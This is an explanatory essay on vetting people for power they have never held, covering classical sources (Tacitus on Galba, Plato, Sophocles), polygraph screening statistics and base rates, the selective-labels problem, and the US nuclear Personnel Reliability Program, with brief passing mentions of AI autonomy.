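# Vetting people for power they do not yet hold

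## What is hard about judging people for power they have never held?

Vetting means checking a candidate's past, character and circumstances before granting them power or access. Armed forces vet the crews who handle nuclear weapons, and governments vet officials before letting them read secret files. Parties, electorates and ruling families judge future presidents and heirs more loosely. AI developers now face a related question when they decide how much a system may do without a person approving each step. All of them have to predict how a candidate will behave in a position the candidate has never held.

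The Roman emperor Galba is an example of such a prediction going wrong. He took the throne in AD 68, after Nero's fall, and about seven months later soldiers who had gone over to a rival killed him. Tacitus wrote in *The Histories* that "had he never been emperor, no one would have doubted his ability to reign". Galba had served with distinction in Germany, governed Africa wisely and Nearer Spain fairly, and come through the reigns of five emperors with his fortune intact. But he had never held the highest office, and observers had misread part of what he did before it. It is hard to tell a cautious governor from an idle one when emperors kill prominent men, and Tacitus thought that the dangers of the age had let Galba's apathy pass for prudence.

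### Access, authority and power

A candidate might receive access, authority or power, which ordinary speech confuses. Access is the ability to reach something, such as a weapon, a file or a safe. Authority is a recognised right to decide or command. Power is the capacity to make things happen, even when others resist. A technician who services a warhead has access to it but no authority to use it. Otho, the rival who overthrew Galba, had more authority than power. On the day the soldiers made him emperor, they demanded the death of Marius Celsus, a consul-elect who had stayed loyal to Galba. Tacitus remarks that Otho could order crimes but could not yet prevent them. To save Celsus, Otho had to feign anger, arrest him and promise him a worse punishment later.

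What vetters need to predict depends on whether a person will be given access, authority or great power. People vetting for access mostly worry about theft, leaks and sabotage. With authority, poor judgement can do as much harm as bad faith. With great power, a further worry is that nobody will be able to correct the holder afterwards.

### Why good conduct may not carry over

People who vet candidates want to discover a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, a candidate is disposed to misuse an office if and only if they would misuse it if they held it. The candidate has not held the office yet, so everything in their file comes from other conditions.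 The file may mislead for at least three separate reasons.

**The candidate may conceal.** Someone who wants an office and knows they are being watched has a motive to behave as a trustworthy person would. Romans suspected this of Tiberius before he succeeded Augustus in AD 14. They gossiped that he had spent his supposed retirement on Rhodes in anger, hypocrisy and secret vice, and that a cruelty he normally suppressed still broke out now and then. Historians wrote this up after his reign had turned bad, so hindsight may have shaped the account. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile but survives a blow because the packing absorbs it. They call the packing a "masker", and supervision can similarly mask a clerk's dishonesty. Since another formal interview adds little, the remedy is to look for evidence from situations where the candidate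 had no reason to perform, such as records from before they wanted the office or accounts from people they had no need to please.

**Power may change the candidate.** In this case the candidate hides nothing, because the change has not yet happened when the check is made. Vespasian, who won the throne at the end of AD 69, had a doubtful reputation beforehand, but Tacitus calls him the first emperor to change for the better. Herodotus's *Histories* describes a change for the worse. In it, the Persian noble Otanes argues that a monarch's power, which nobody can call to account, would stir even the best man on earth "to unaccustomed thoughts". Psychologists have since studied this idea in the laboratory.

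Gaining power can change a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, a device called an electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live when a conductor is about to touch it. A technician who tests the wire's inner state beforehand will correctly find it dead, but will still get a shock on touching it. The philosopher David Lewis revised the definition of a disposition by asking what an object would do if it kept its present inner nature for long enough. That may rescue the definition, but it doesn't help an institution, which has to deal with whatever the candidate becomes. No check before the appointment can guard against such a change, so the institution needs continued observation, fixed terms and someone able to remove the person from office.

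**Office may bring situations that earlier life never contained.** Even if a candidate is honest and does not change, the record then holds no comparable case. Galba's frugality, for example, had done him no harm as a subject, but Plutarch notes in *Life of Galba* that people saw it as meanness once he was emperor. The soldiers expected the gift of money that was customary even in peacetime, and he refused to pay it. According to Tacitus, everyone agreed that the smallest show of generosity would have won them over.

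Part of the difficulty is that words like "trustworthy" are vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "fragile" does not specify what causes the breaking, which surely includes striking but may also include twisting or shaking. "Trustworthy" is even vaguer, since a person may be trustworthy with cash but not with secrets, or with both until somebody threatens their children. The remedy is to work out which situations the office will bring and test the candidate in them beforehand, through rehearsal or in a smaller post with the same pressures. If that is not possible, an institution can redesign the office so that those situations do not arise.

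These remedies cannot replace one another, and they can interfere with one another. A trial post helps with unfamiliar situations, but it also lets an ambitious candidate practise strategic concealment, behaving well under observation to gain power they can later misuse. Continued observation can catch a change of character, unless the officeholder controls the observers. Secret inquiries into a candidate's past may expose a fraud, but they cannot show how an honest person will change.

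### The Greek versions

In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Creon inherits the throne of Thebes after the two sons of Oedipus kill each other. He declares that nobody can fully know a man's character, will or judgement until the man has been tested by ruling and making laws. He then forbids anyone to bury Polyneices, one of the dead brothers, and by the end of the play this edict has led to the deaths of his niece, his son and his wife. The Thebans learn what Creon is like only once he is ruling them. Taken strictly, his maxim is useless to anyone who has to choose a ruler, because the proof comes after the appointment, though the word "fully" leaves room for partial knowledge beforehand.

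A shorter version, "rule will show the man", goes back to Bias, a sage of the sixth century BC. Aristotle quotes it in *Nicomachean Ethics* and explains that many people can exercise virtue in their own affairs but not in their dealings with others, which a ruler cannot avoid. On this reading, a man can rule badly without having lied about himself or been corrupted by power, because he needed less virtue in private life. This is more hopeful than Creon's view. If the difficulty lies in being responsible for other people, then a candidate's treatment of pupils, servants or junior officers should be some evidence of how he would rule. How much is an empirical question that Aristotle does not take up.

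The classic treatment of concealment is in Plato's *The Republic*, where Glaucon puts the case for injustice to Socrates. He tells of a shepherd named Gyges who finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. After testing it several times, Gyges gets himself chosen as a messenger to the king's court, seduces the queen, and with her help kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says a just man and an unjust man would act alike if each had such a ring, because people act justly only when they cannot safely do otherwise.

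Glaucon's next step is more damaging for anyone who vets. He says the highest injustice is "to be deemed just when you are not", so the accomplished wrongdoer will have an excellent reputation. If honest people and the ablest of the dishonest both have spotless files, vetters cannot tell them apart by their files. Glaucon's answer is to take away the reward for seeming good. Everyone would think the just man a villain until he died, which would show whether he cared for justice or for the honours that came with it. The reasoning is good, since decent conduct is better evidence when the candidate gives something up for it. But the test is hopeless as a procedure because it takes a lifetime and ruins the honest people it is meant to certify.

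Socrates later proposes something closer to a working selection system in the third book of *The Republic*. Examiners watch the city's future guardians from youth and set them tasks in which they are likely to forget their duty or let someone talk them out of it. They also subject the candidates to toil, pain and conflict. They take them into terrors, as a trainer leads colts into noise to see whether they shy, and then into enjoyments. Those who come through unspoiled at every age become rulers, and the examiners reject the rest.

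Glaucon's own argument is an objection to this scheme. Candidates who pass the trials receive office, and honours in life and after death, so anyone who knows this has a strong reason to behave well until he has secured them. The trials also don't involve any ruling. But Socrates does not rely on them alone, and the oldest detailed plan for testing rulers in advance also limits what they could gain by turning bad. When Glaucon assures him that the city's armed defenders are already well educated, Socrates replies that he "cannot be so confident". He denies them gold, silver, all but the most necessary property, and any house that others may not enter, because he fears they will turn on the citizens like watchdogs turning on sheep.

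### What a fair track record would need

Galba himself had to vet an heir in January 69. He chose Piso Licinianus, who was about thirty and known for strict morals, over Otho, Galba's own relatives and Piso's elder brother. In the speech Tacitus gives him, Galba says that Piso has known only misfortune and that success is the harder test, because flattery will wear down his character. Soldiers murdered Piso after four days as heir, so nobody can say whether Galba chose well. Nobody can say how Piso's brother would have ruled either. Otho was the only rejected candidate Rome saw in office, because he seized the power Galba had refused him.

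The brother's case is typical. Nobody sees how rejected candidates would have used power they never got, and similar gaps arise wherever an institution selects people. Statisticians call this the problem of "selective labels". *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice among the affected fields, and describes the process formally. A decision-maker observes a candidate's features X, computes a score f(X), accepts the candidate if the score reaches a threshold τ, and sees the outcome Y only for those accepted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody learns whether he or she would have failed to appear or committed another crime, which are the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict.

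Some invented numbers show how much this hides. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 people, rejects 100, and later finds that 9 of the 900 it accepted have betrayed its trust. Those 9 are false negatives, untrustworthy candidates whom the check passed. Now suppose that only 1 of the rejected 100 would have done the same. Then the rejected were no worse than the accepted, the agency might as well have drawn names from a hat, and it turned away 99 trustworthy people, who are false positives. But if 50 of the 100 would have betrayed it, the agency stopped 50 betrayals out of 59, which is impressive. Its records are identical in the two cases. (Betrayal is often much rarer than this, which makes matters worse.)

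Medical schools face a milder form of the same problem. Eva and colleagues (2012), in *Medical School Admission Using the Multiple Mini-Interview*, note that schools cannot determine how rejected applicants would have performed, and that selection affects the correlations observed among those accepted. If everyone admitted scored well, their scores may vary too little to correlate strongly with later performance, so a low correlation may mean that the test is useless or that it has already screened out the weak applicants. Kulatunga-Moruzi and Norman, in *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes*, addressed this by comparing applicants whom McMaster University had accepted with others it had not accepted. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces went further and sent about a thousand applicants into pilot training regardless of their test scores. The consequences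 of trainee pilots failing a course are tolerable, but no government is going to test its checks by giving nuclear weapons to people who failed them.

The difficulty also arises with AI systems. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, asks how to evaluate an unproven AI system in a field where people currently trust only humans to decide. The available data come from the human decisions that the system is meant to improve, so the data have the same gaps as those decisions.

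A fair track record would therefore need three things. First, the predictions must be written down before the outcome, in terms specific enough to turn out wrong. Tacitus's verdict on Galba fails this test because he wrote it a generation after the murder, and it is easy to claim afterwards what everyone "would have" thought. Second, somebody must have observed the outcomes, including misconduct that an office-holder had the means to hide. Third, there must be a comparison group of people who failed the check and got the power anyway, or who got it without any check. Without one, a low rate of betrayal may reflect either good vetting or a population in which few people would ever have betrayed anyone.

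Most institutions that vet people for great power lack predictions recorded in advance, evidence to check them against, or both. There is plenty of evidence of how rulers behaved, but there are few dated predictions of how they would behave. Nuclear and clearance programmes record their verdicts but seldom learn what the people they rejected would have done.

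## How much can a test reveal when betrayal is rare?

Even if an agency could learn how the people it rejected would have behaved, and so knew exactly how accurate its checks were, it might still be unable to pick out the traitors because there are so few of them. A good test still flags some loyal people by mistake, and when nearly everyone who takes it is loyal, nearly everyone it flags will be loyal too.

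### From a test result to a probability

Let the base rate, b, be the share of a group who would betray the agency. The test's sensitivity, s, is the share of those people it flags, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of trustworthy people it flags. In a group of N people the test then flags sbN who are untrustworthy and f(1 − b)N who are trustworthy. Dividing the untrustworthy people it flags by everyone it flags gives the chance that a flagged person is untrustworthy:

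P(untrustworthy, given a flag) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds after a flag = b/(1 − b) × s/f

Here b/(1 − b) is the odds that a person is a traitor before the test, and s/f is how strongly a flag counts against them. A test that flags 80% of traitors and 16% of loyal people multiplies the odds by 5. If half the group are traitors, a flag raises the odds of guilt from 1:1 to 5:1. If one person in 1,000 is a traitor, the same flag raises them from 1:999 to about 1:200. People easily confuse the chance that a traitor fails the test, which is 80% in both cases, with the chance that someone who fails is a traitor, which is about 0.5% in the second case.

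### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to the polygraph, or lie detector, which records changes in breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, asked a committee of scientists to review the evidence for it. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), gives results for a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, using either a suspicious threshold or a lenient one. The last two rows of the table below follow from its figures.

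| | Suspicious threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,250 |

With the suspicious threshold, the agency has to find 8 spies among 1,606 suspects, and it still misses two others. The lenient threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. The agency also learns little from a pass under the lenient threshold, because the chance that a given employee was a spy was only 1 in 1,000 before the test.

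Someone who fails a test on the same machine is far more likely to be guilty in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail will be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council found that the base rate mattered much more than the threshold or the test's accuracy. For each guilty person it flags, the test flags about 1,000 times as many innocent people when one person in 1,000 is guilty as when half are.

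The worked example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test would rate a randomly chosen spy as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee, which is different from the share of people it judges correctly. An index of 0.5 would be guesswork and 1 would be perfect. The committee thought 0.90 was more than real screening could achieve.

One reason is that all 57 studies the committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In such a study, the liar knows what he did and the examiner knows what to ask about. An examiner screening staff has to ask something like whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. The National Research Council pointed out that two employees guilty of the same small lapse may understand that question differently and react differently to it. Laboratory subjects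 also have much less to lose than people whose careers are at stake. In field studies, examiners sometimes already knew the evidence in the case, and researchers often could not independently establish who had lied.

A real spy may also try to beat the test. Fienberg (2002), the statistician who chaired the committee, noted in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, his statement at the report's launch, that the example assumes no spy uses countermeasures, which are deliberate mental or physical tricks to alter the readings. The people the agency most wants to catch have the most reason to learn these tricks.

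Vetting has a further problem, because the agency wants to know what applicants will do later but can only ask about what they have already done. Someone who lies about past drug use may or may not be more likely to sell secrets. The committee found no explicit statement of a plausible theory connecting the two, and no evidence for one.

Polygraph examiners dispute some of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the American Polygraph Association cited 80 research projects since 1980 that it said showed accuracy of 80% to 98%. The association conceded that most of them dealt with specific events, but saw no reason to expect much lower accuracy from screening. Even if the test correctly classified 98% of spies and 98% of loyal staff, it would flag about 200 loyal people among the 10,000 employees along with nearly all 10 spies. A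 person who failed would have only about a 1 in 21 chance of being a spy. This test would be far better than the one in the table, but failing it would not be enough to justify sacking anyone.

### Choosing the threshold

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so the right place for it depends on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of accepting an untrustworthy candidate and R the cost of rejecting a trustworthy one. If p is the chance that a particular candidate is untrustworthy, accepting them has an expected cost of pM and rejecting them has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

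p/(1 − p) > R/M

If a missed traitor does 500 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the agency should turn away anyone whose odds of betrayal are above 1 to 500. Someone who fails the test under the suspicious threshold has odds of about 1 to 200, so the agency should reject them even though they are almost certainly innocent.

By the committee's figures, an agency that dismissed everyone who failed would stop 2 spies and lose 39 loyal employees at the lenient threshold, or about 20 employees for each spy. Moving to the suspicious threshold would stop 6 more spies but lose another 1,559 loyal employees, or about 260 for each additional spy. The agency should therefore choose the suspicious threshold only if it thinks a spy does more harm than the loss of 260 loyal employees. If it thinks the harm is equal to losing between 20 and 260, the lenient threshold is better. If it thinks the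 harm is less than losing 20, it should not dismiss people on this test.

For most jobs, turning away 260 good people to exclude one bad one would be absurd. It may be justified for a post whose holder could help to steal or fire a nuclear weapon, particularly if the people turned away are applicants with other careers open to them. The National Research Council judged that wrongly failing an applicant does much less harm than wrongly failing an employee, whose skills the government has paid for and may struggle to replace. In the worked example, an agency with plenty of applicants cuts the risk from a post about twentyfold by replacing someone who failed with someone who passed. This can justify declining to appoint the person who failed, but not treating them as a traitor, since they almost certainly aren't one.

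The argument also holds only if the test works to some extent. If a test flags traitors and loyal people at the same rate, s/f is 1, and the agency can reject nine candidates in ten without making the remaining tenth any safer. Wrongful rejections can harm security too. The National Research Council cites an earlier commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years, and devastated morale. The council's committee declined to recommend a numerical cost-benefit analysis, because nobody could estimate many of the quantities well and reasonable people would disagree about how to weigh them. Still, setting a threshold without any view of M and R would be odd, since every threshold implies one.

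Doctors often accept weak screening tests because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised that if agencies used it for screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation. The odds of guilt after a failed test are 1 to 200, so investigators must find evidence strong enough to multiply those odds by 200 before guilt is even as likely as innocence. Repeating the polygraph will not provide that evidence, since a loyal employee who failed the first time because of nerves may well be nervous again.

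### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of screening can accept this arithmetic and reply that the main purpose is to deter misconduct and prompt confessions rather than to catch liars. Some employees who expect a polygraph may decide not to break the rules, and some who already have will confess when an examiner tells them that a reading looks suspicious. A Defense Department study described by the Federation of American Scientists counted 3,903 admissions of misconduct in 2010–11, from undisclosed foreign contacts to crimes. The department ran 43,434 examinations in 2011, some of them for criminal inquiries rather than screening. According to the study, most of the damaging information would never have come out without the polygraph.

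The National Research Council thought screening probably had some value of this kind, but said the value came from people's belief in the machine, not its accuracy. It knew of no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph examiner than to an interrogator using an inert machine they believe is a polygraph. The Defense Department's count does not settle this, because it has no comparison with interviews that used a fake machine or no machine. The count also mixes minor infractions with felonies, and a trained foreign agent is the person least likely to blurt something out.

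The evidence on deterrence was even weaker, and the committee was struck by how little research there was. A test may deter employees even if its threshold for failing is lenient, as long as they are unsure where that threshold is. Much of the deterrent effect would disappear if everyone knew that nobody ever failed. Agencies therefore depend on the test's reputation, which the published science undermines, and Fienberg warned that "in the long run, utility depends on validity".

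The committee worried most that officials themselves believed in the polygraph. In several agencies, including the FBI, it encountered a widespread view that passing the test "clears" a person. In the worked example, a pass under the lenient threshold lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. An agency that relaxes its other precautions because of such a small reduction has probably made itself less safe.

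### What US agencies do now

In 2006, the Energy Department began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening, according to the Congressional Research Service. The number of staff it expected to cover fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. Causes included signs of an undisclosed foreign relationship, but also random selection for a counterintelligence review. The department's regulation *10 C.F.R. § 709.25* forbids it to take adverse action against anyone solely because of a polygraph result.

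Screening continues elsewhere. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), a policy from the office that oversees US intelligence, lets each agency head decide whether to use polygraphs in vetting people for classified access. The basic examination covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks, unreported foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government systems. An expanded version adds crime, drugs and lying on security forms. Agencies may test people before granting access and at regular or irregular intervals afterwards. Refusing to take part can count against a person.

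Under a separate rule, agencies have been unable since 2017 to deny or revoke a clearance on an examiner's reading of the charts without other significant information, according to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Must Clarify Polygraph Policy* (2018). *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, a guide on a recruitment site, notes that the Defense Department can still withhold a particular kind of access if passing the test was a condition of it. The guide also gives the last figures the department published, for fiscal 2002. Of 8,512 people who took the basic examination, 8,245 passed. None of the other 267 had lost access by the time of the report, though 20 cases were still open. Those figures suggest a very lenient threshold, which would miss most spies.

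The scientific assessment of polygraphs does not seem to have changed since the 2003 report. A commentary in Defense One (2025) says that assessments published in 2019 reached the same conclusion. Agencies are nonetheless increasingly using polygraphs to look for leakers. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was testing employees to find out who had talked to the press, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). That October the Washington Post reported a Pentagon plan for random tests at headquarters, in a story excerpted in *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers*.

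In 2026, investigators polygraphed some of the country's highest-ranking military officers after classified details of weapons stockpiles appeared in the media, CBS News reported in *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). About 50 of those tested were from the Joint Staff, according to Loving (2026) in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*. By late November, the Justice Department was threatening to polygraph its own senior officials, according to McHardy (2026) in *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

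The polygraph is better suited to leak hunts than to routine screening, because the examiner can ask about a known event and few people had access to the secret. But if one of 50 people tested is the leaker, and the test performs as well as the suspicious one in the committee's example, it would probably flag the leaker and about 8 innocent colleagues. Each person who failed would then have roughly a 9% chance of being guilty. In the stockpile case, two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking. The leaker may not have been tested, or may have passed.

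### The rule of three

An institution may also rely on a clean record. Suppose a technician has handled dangerous material n times without a violation, and that each occasion carried the same chance p of one, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. To see how bad the technician could be, find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

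(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After a thousand clean trials, the upper bound is about 0.3%. After 30, the rule gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

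The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that this technician is safe, which depends on the base rate, as it does with the polygraph. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a million occasions, an institution would need about three million clean trials.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble the situation that matters, for people and AI systems alike. Galba's years of governing provinces did not test how he would rule as emperor. A spy waiting for one particular document will behave perfectly until it crosses his desk, however long his supervisors watch him. Even a fair sample of ordinary working days may miss the rare case. Suppose a clerk would certainly take a large bribe, and that such an offer comes on one working day in 10,000. He has about a 90% chance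 of getting through 1,000 days with a clean record. The rule of three would then correctly put his failure rate below 0.3% a day, even though he would take the bribe whenever someone offered it.

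## How does the US military decide who may handle nuclear weapons, and how well has it worked?

In October 1958, an American master sergeant who worked with nuclear weapons at RAF Sculthorpe, an air base in eastern England, shut himself in a building with a pistol and threatened to kill himself. He came out unharmed after several hours, but the story reached the newspapers, and in some versions he had threatened to set off a bomb. This incident often opens accounts of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), the US military's scheme for certifying and monitoring people who work with nuclear weapons.

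The Stanford physician Herbert Abrams, who studied the risk of accidental nuclear war, reports in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) that the Air Force asked psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists in 1957–58 how human failings might defeat nuclear safeguards. These experts concluded that good screening might make an unauthorised launch less likely, but that nobody could safeguard every act involving a nuclear weapon. The Defense Department set up the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) in the early 1960s and still runs it.

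### Critical and controlled positions

The current rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds the Air Force's own requirements.

A unit first identifies which of its jobs are "critical" or "controlled" and therefore require certification. A position is critical if the holder has access to a weapon and knows enough to interfere with it unnoticed, can help to launch one, or controls the codes and messages that authorise a launch. Bomber pilots, missile crews and submarine commanders hold critical positions. A position is controlled if the holder has access to a weapon but not the technical knowledge, like a crane operator, or guards the weapons. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification.

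The Department of Defense does not count people as having access to a nuclear weapon while certified staff are escorting or watching them, provided that those staff could recognise an unauthorised act. Supervision replaces vetting in these cases. For example, an uncertified electrician can work near a weapon beside someone who knows what tampering looks like.

### How someone gets certified

A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, uses several checks to decide who may handle nuclear weapons. The official must have enough contact with subordinates to keep judging them.

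The first is a security investigation, normally completed within the past five years. Critical positions require eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, and controlled positions require eligibility for a Secret clearance. Some people in nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests.

Next, a specially trained clinician reads the candidate's health records, examines the candidate only if the records are inadequate, and refers the candidate to a mental health specialist if something suggests the need. In 1986, Abrams urged the military to have a physician examine every candidate and to use standard psychological tests, because records often contain no sign of a serious problem. The clinician advises the certifying official on anything that might affect reliability but does not make the decision.

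The official then reads the candidate's personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The interview must be separate from the routine briefing for newcomers. It is as much a warning as a test, since the official explains the standards and the duty to report one's own problems and those of colleagues. There is also a drug test, which the Department of the Air Force requires within 30 duty days of a person's first certification and then, for military personnel, every calendar year.

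Finally, the certifying official makes what the Department of Defense calls an "overall common sense judgment". The guidelines cover debt, crime, alcohol, drugs, mental illness, sexual harassment and security breaches. For each, they list circumstances that may excuse it, such as the passage of time or successful treatment. A few findings disqualify a candidate automatically, including drug trafficking and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. So does the official's "loss of confidence" in the person, which could be for almost any reason.

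A unit that urgently needs someone in a critical position can give them interim certification before the investigation is finished. But it may not put two people with interim certification in the same two-person team. This is a sensible precaution, because the team is supposed to work even if one member turns out to be unreliable.

### Watching people afterwards

The military continues to evaluate people after certifying them, for as long as they hold the job. Abrams quotes a 1963 paper by Christy and Rasmussen, who found that the most dangerous situations in the Navy had involved men who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when first assigned to sensitive duties. If that is typical, even a perfect entry check would miss such men, because they would not yet have a disturbance to detect.

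Commanders must observe their people frequently, on and off duty. Everyone in the programme must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. The Department of the Air Force warns that failing to report may cast doubt on a person's own reliability. Medical staff must tell the certifying official at once about a sedating or mind-altering prescription that could impair critical decisions. If someone has been away for more than 60 days and nobody could evaluate them during that time, the unit rechecks their records and interviews them before they return to nuclear work.

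An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months and extend the suspension to a year. Decertification, which removes someone previously certified as reliable from nuclear duties, is more formal. The official gives written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior reviewing official must approve. The decision stays on the person's permanent record, though reinstatement is possible. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder, for example, can apply for reinstatement after intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

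Wrongly suspending a reliable technician from nuclear weapons work for a few weeks harms them far less than rejecting them would, so a commander can reasonably suspend people on weak evidence and investigate afterwards.

The Department of the Air Force also insists that removal is not a punishment. The programme depends on people volunteering damaging information, and they will volunteer less if they expect to suffer for it. But someone who admits a drinking problem may still lose the work they trained for.

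Commanders know their people better than an outside psychiatrist would, but they also have shifts to fill, which gives them a reason to overlook problems. Abrams describes a 1969 case in which an Air Force major who was short of staff kept three men on nuclear security duty after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems. At an Army missile site, a company commander ignored a request for a drug detection programme for three months, knowing that he was unlikely to get replacements. Abrams wanted outside professionals to do the monitoring, but the Defense Department still calls the PRP "the commander's program".

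### What the decertification figures can show

Unlike most vetting institutions, the PRP has counted the people it approved and later removed. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the Defense Department's annual totals from 1975 to 1990, some of which are below.

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified during the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
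| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years, commanders decertified about 66,000 people. Drug abuse was the most common cause, at 30%. Mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20%, courts-martial and similar offences for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol for 11% and negligence for 8%.

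Abrams attributed the fall in decertifications mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. In a 1980 survey, 27% of service members said they had used drugs in the past 30 days, while in 1988 only 9% said they had used them in the past year. Decertifications stayed close to 5% until 1983 and then dropped sharply, perhaps because testing caught users for a couple of years before it deterred them.

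The decertification rate cannot show whether the screening is good, because good and bad screening can produce the same rate. Three programmes could each decertify 3% of their people in a year. In the first, 3% are unreliable and the commanders find all of them. In the second, 15% are unreliable and the commanders find one in five. In the third, everyone is reliable and the commanders remove 3% by mistake.

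A change in the rate is equally hard to interpret. The rate may fall because entry checks have improved, because fewer people in the wider population take drugs, or because commanders have stopped looking for problems. Abrams found no evidence that monitoring had become lax, and the Defense Department had made it easier to remove people for aberrant behaviour by no longer requiring a medical authority to confirm the problem. The rate also leaves out everyone the programme turned away before certification, and nobody knows what they would have done with access or what the 66,000 would have done had they stayed.

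The Department of Defense still requires each service to report annual totals, with reasons for each decertification. These totals would be hard to compare with the old ones, because Air Force security forces now come under a separate reliability programme with similar standards. Guards used to be a large part of the PRP, and Abrams thought it had shrunk partly because automated security systems had replaced some of them.

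### Were 1,900 unstable people serving at any one time?

Abrams drew an alarming conclusion from the last row of the table. He wrote that the 1990 figures showed at least 1,900 unstable people, on average, in the nuclear forces at any one time. But 1,900 is the number of people whom commanders removed over the whole year. To get from there to the number serving on a given day, one has to know how long they served between becoming unreliable and being found out:

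number serving at any time = number removed per year × average years before removal

If commanders took a month on average to notice, about 160 of these people would have been serving on a typical day. The number would be 950 if they took six months, and 3,800 if they took two years. Abrams's figure is right only if the average delay was exactly a year, and he gives no evidence of how long it was.

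"Unstable" is also too strong a word for many of the people decertified. Psychiatric or behavioural problems accounted for about 27% of decertifications in 1990, or roughly 500 people. Others had a poor attitude or neglected their duties, which is a good reason to take them off nuclear work but doesn't make them dangerous.

On the other hand, the calculation includes only people whom commanders eventually caught. Abrams had pointed out in 1986 that the programme may catch only "the most blatantly unstable or unlucky". The true number serving at any one time could therefore have been well below or well above 1,900. His claim that some unreliable people were always present is better supported, since commanders kept finding them among those who had passed the checks.

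### Four cases at Bangor

Abrams describes four men with links to the submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, who in 1989 and 1990 did things that the PRP is supposed to make less likely. The base had about 5,000 servicemen, of whom 1,024 held PRP certification, and they were responsible for some 1,700 nuclear weapons.

In January 1989, Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility. For several weeks he had talked about suicide, stuck a threaded needle into his arms, and told people that he was a soldier who had died in Vietnam and been reborn. In July, Tommy Metcalf, who helped operate the missile controls on the submarine *Alaska*, answered an advertisement placed by an elderly couple and suffocated them in their home. In August, police arrested Commander William Pawlyk, a reservist who had held a command at Bangor, for stabbing a man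 and a woman to death.

The following January, Shyam Drizpaul, a 23-year-old with the same job as Metcalf on the submarine *Michigan*, shot and killed two crewmates in their living quarters. He then tried to buy another pistol at a pawn shop, where he killed the clerk and wounded her brother, before shooting himself in a motel. A lawyer for his family disputed this account and argued that Drizpaul was also a murder victim. All four men had been certified under the PRP, and recent reviews had found nothing that might have disqualified any of them.

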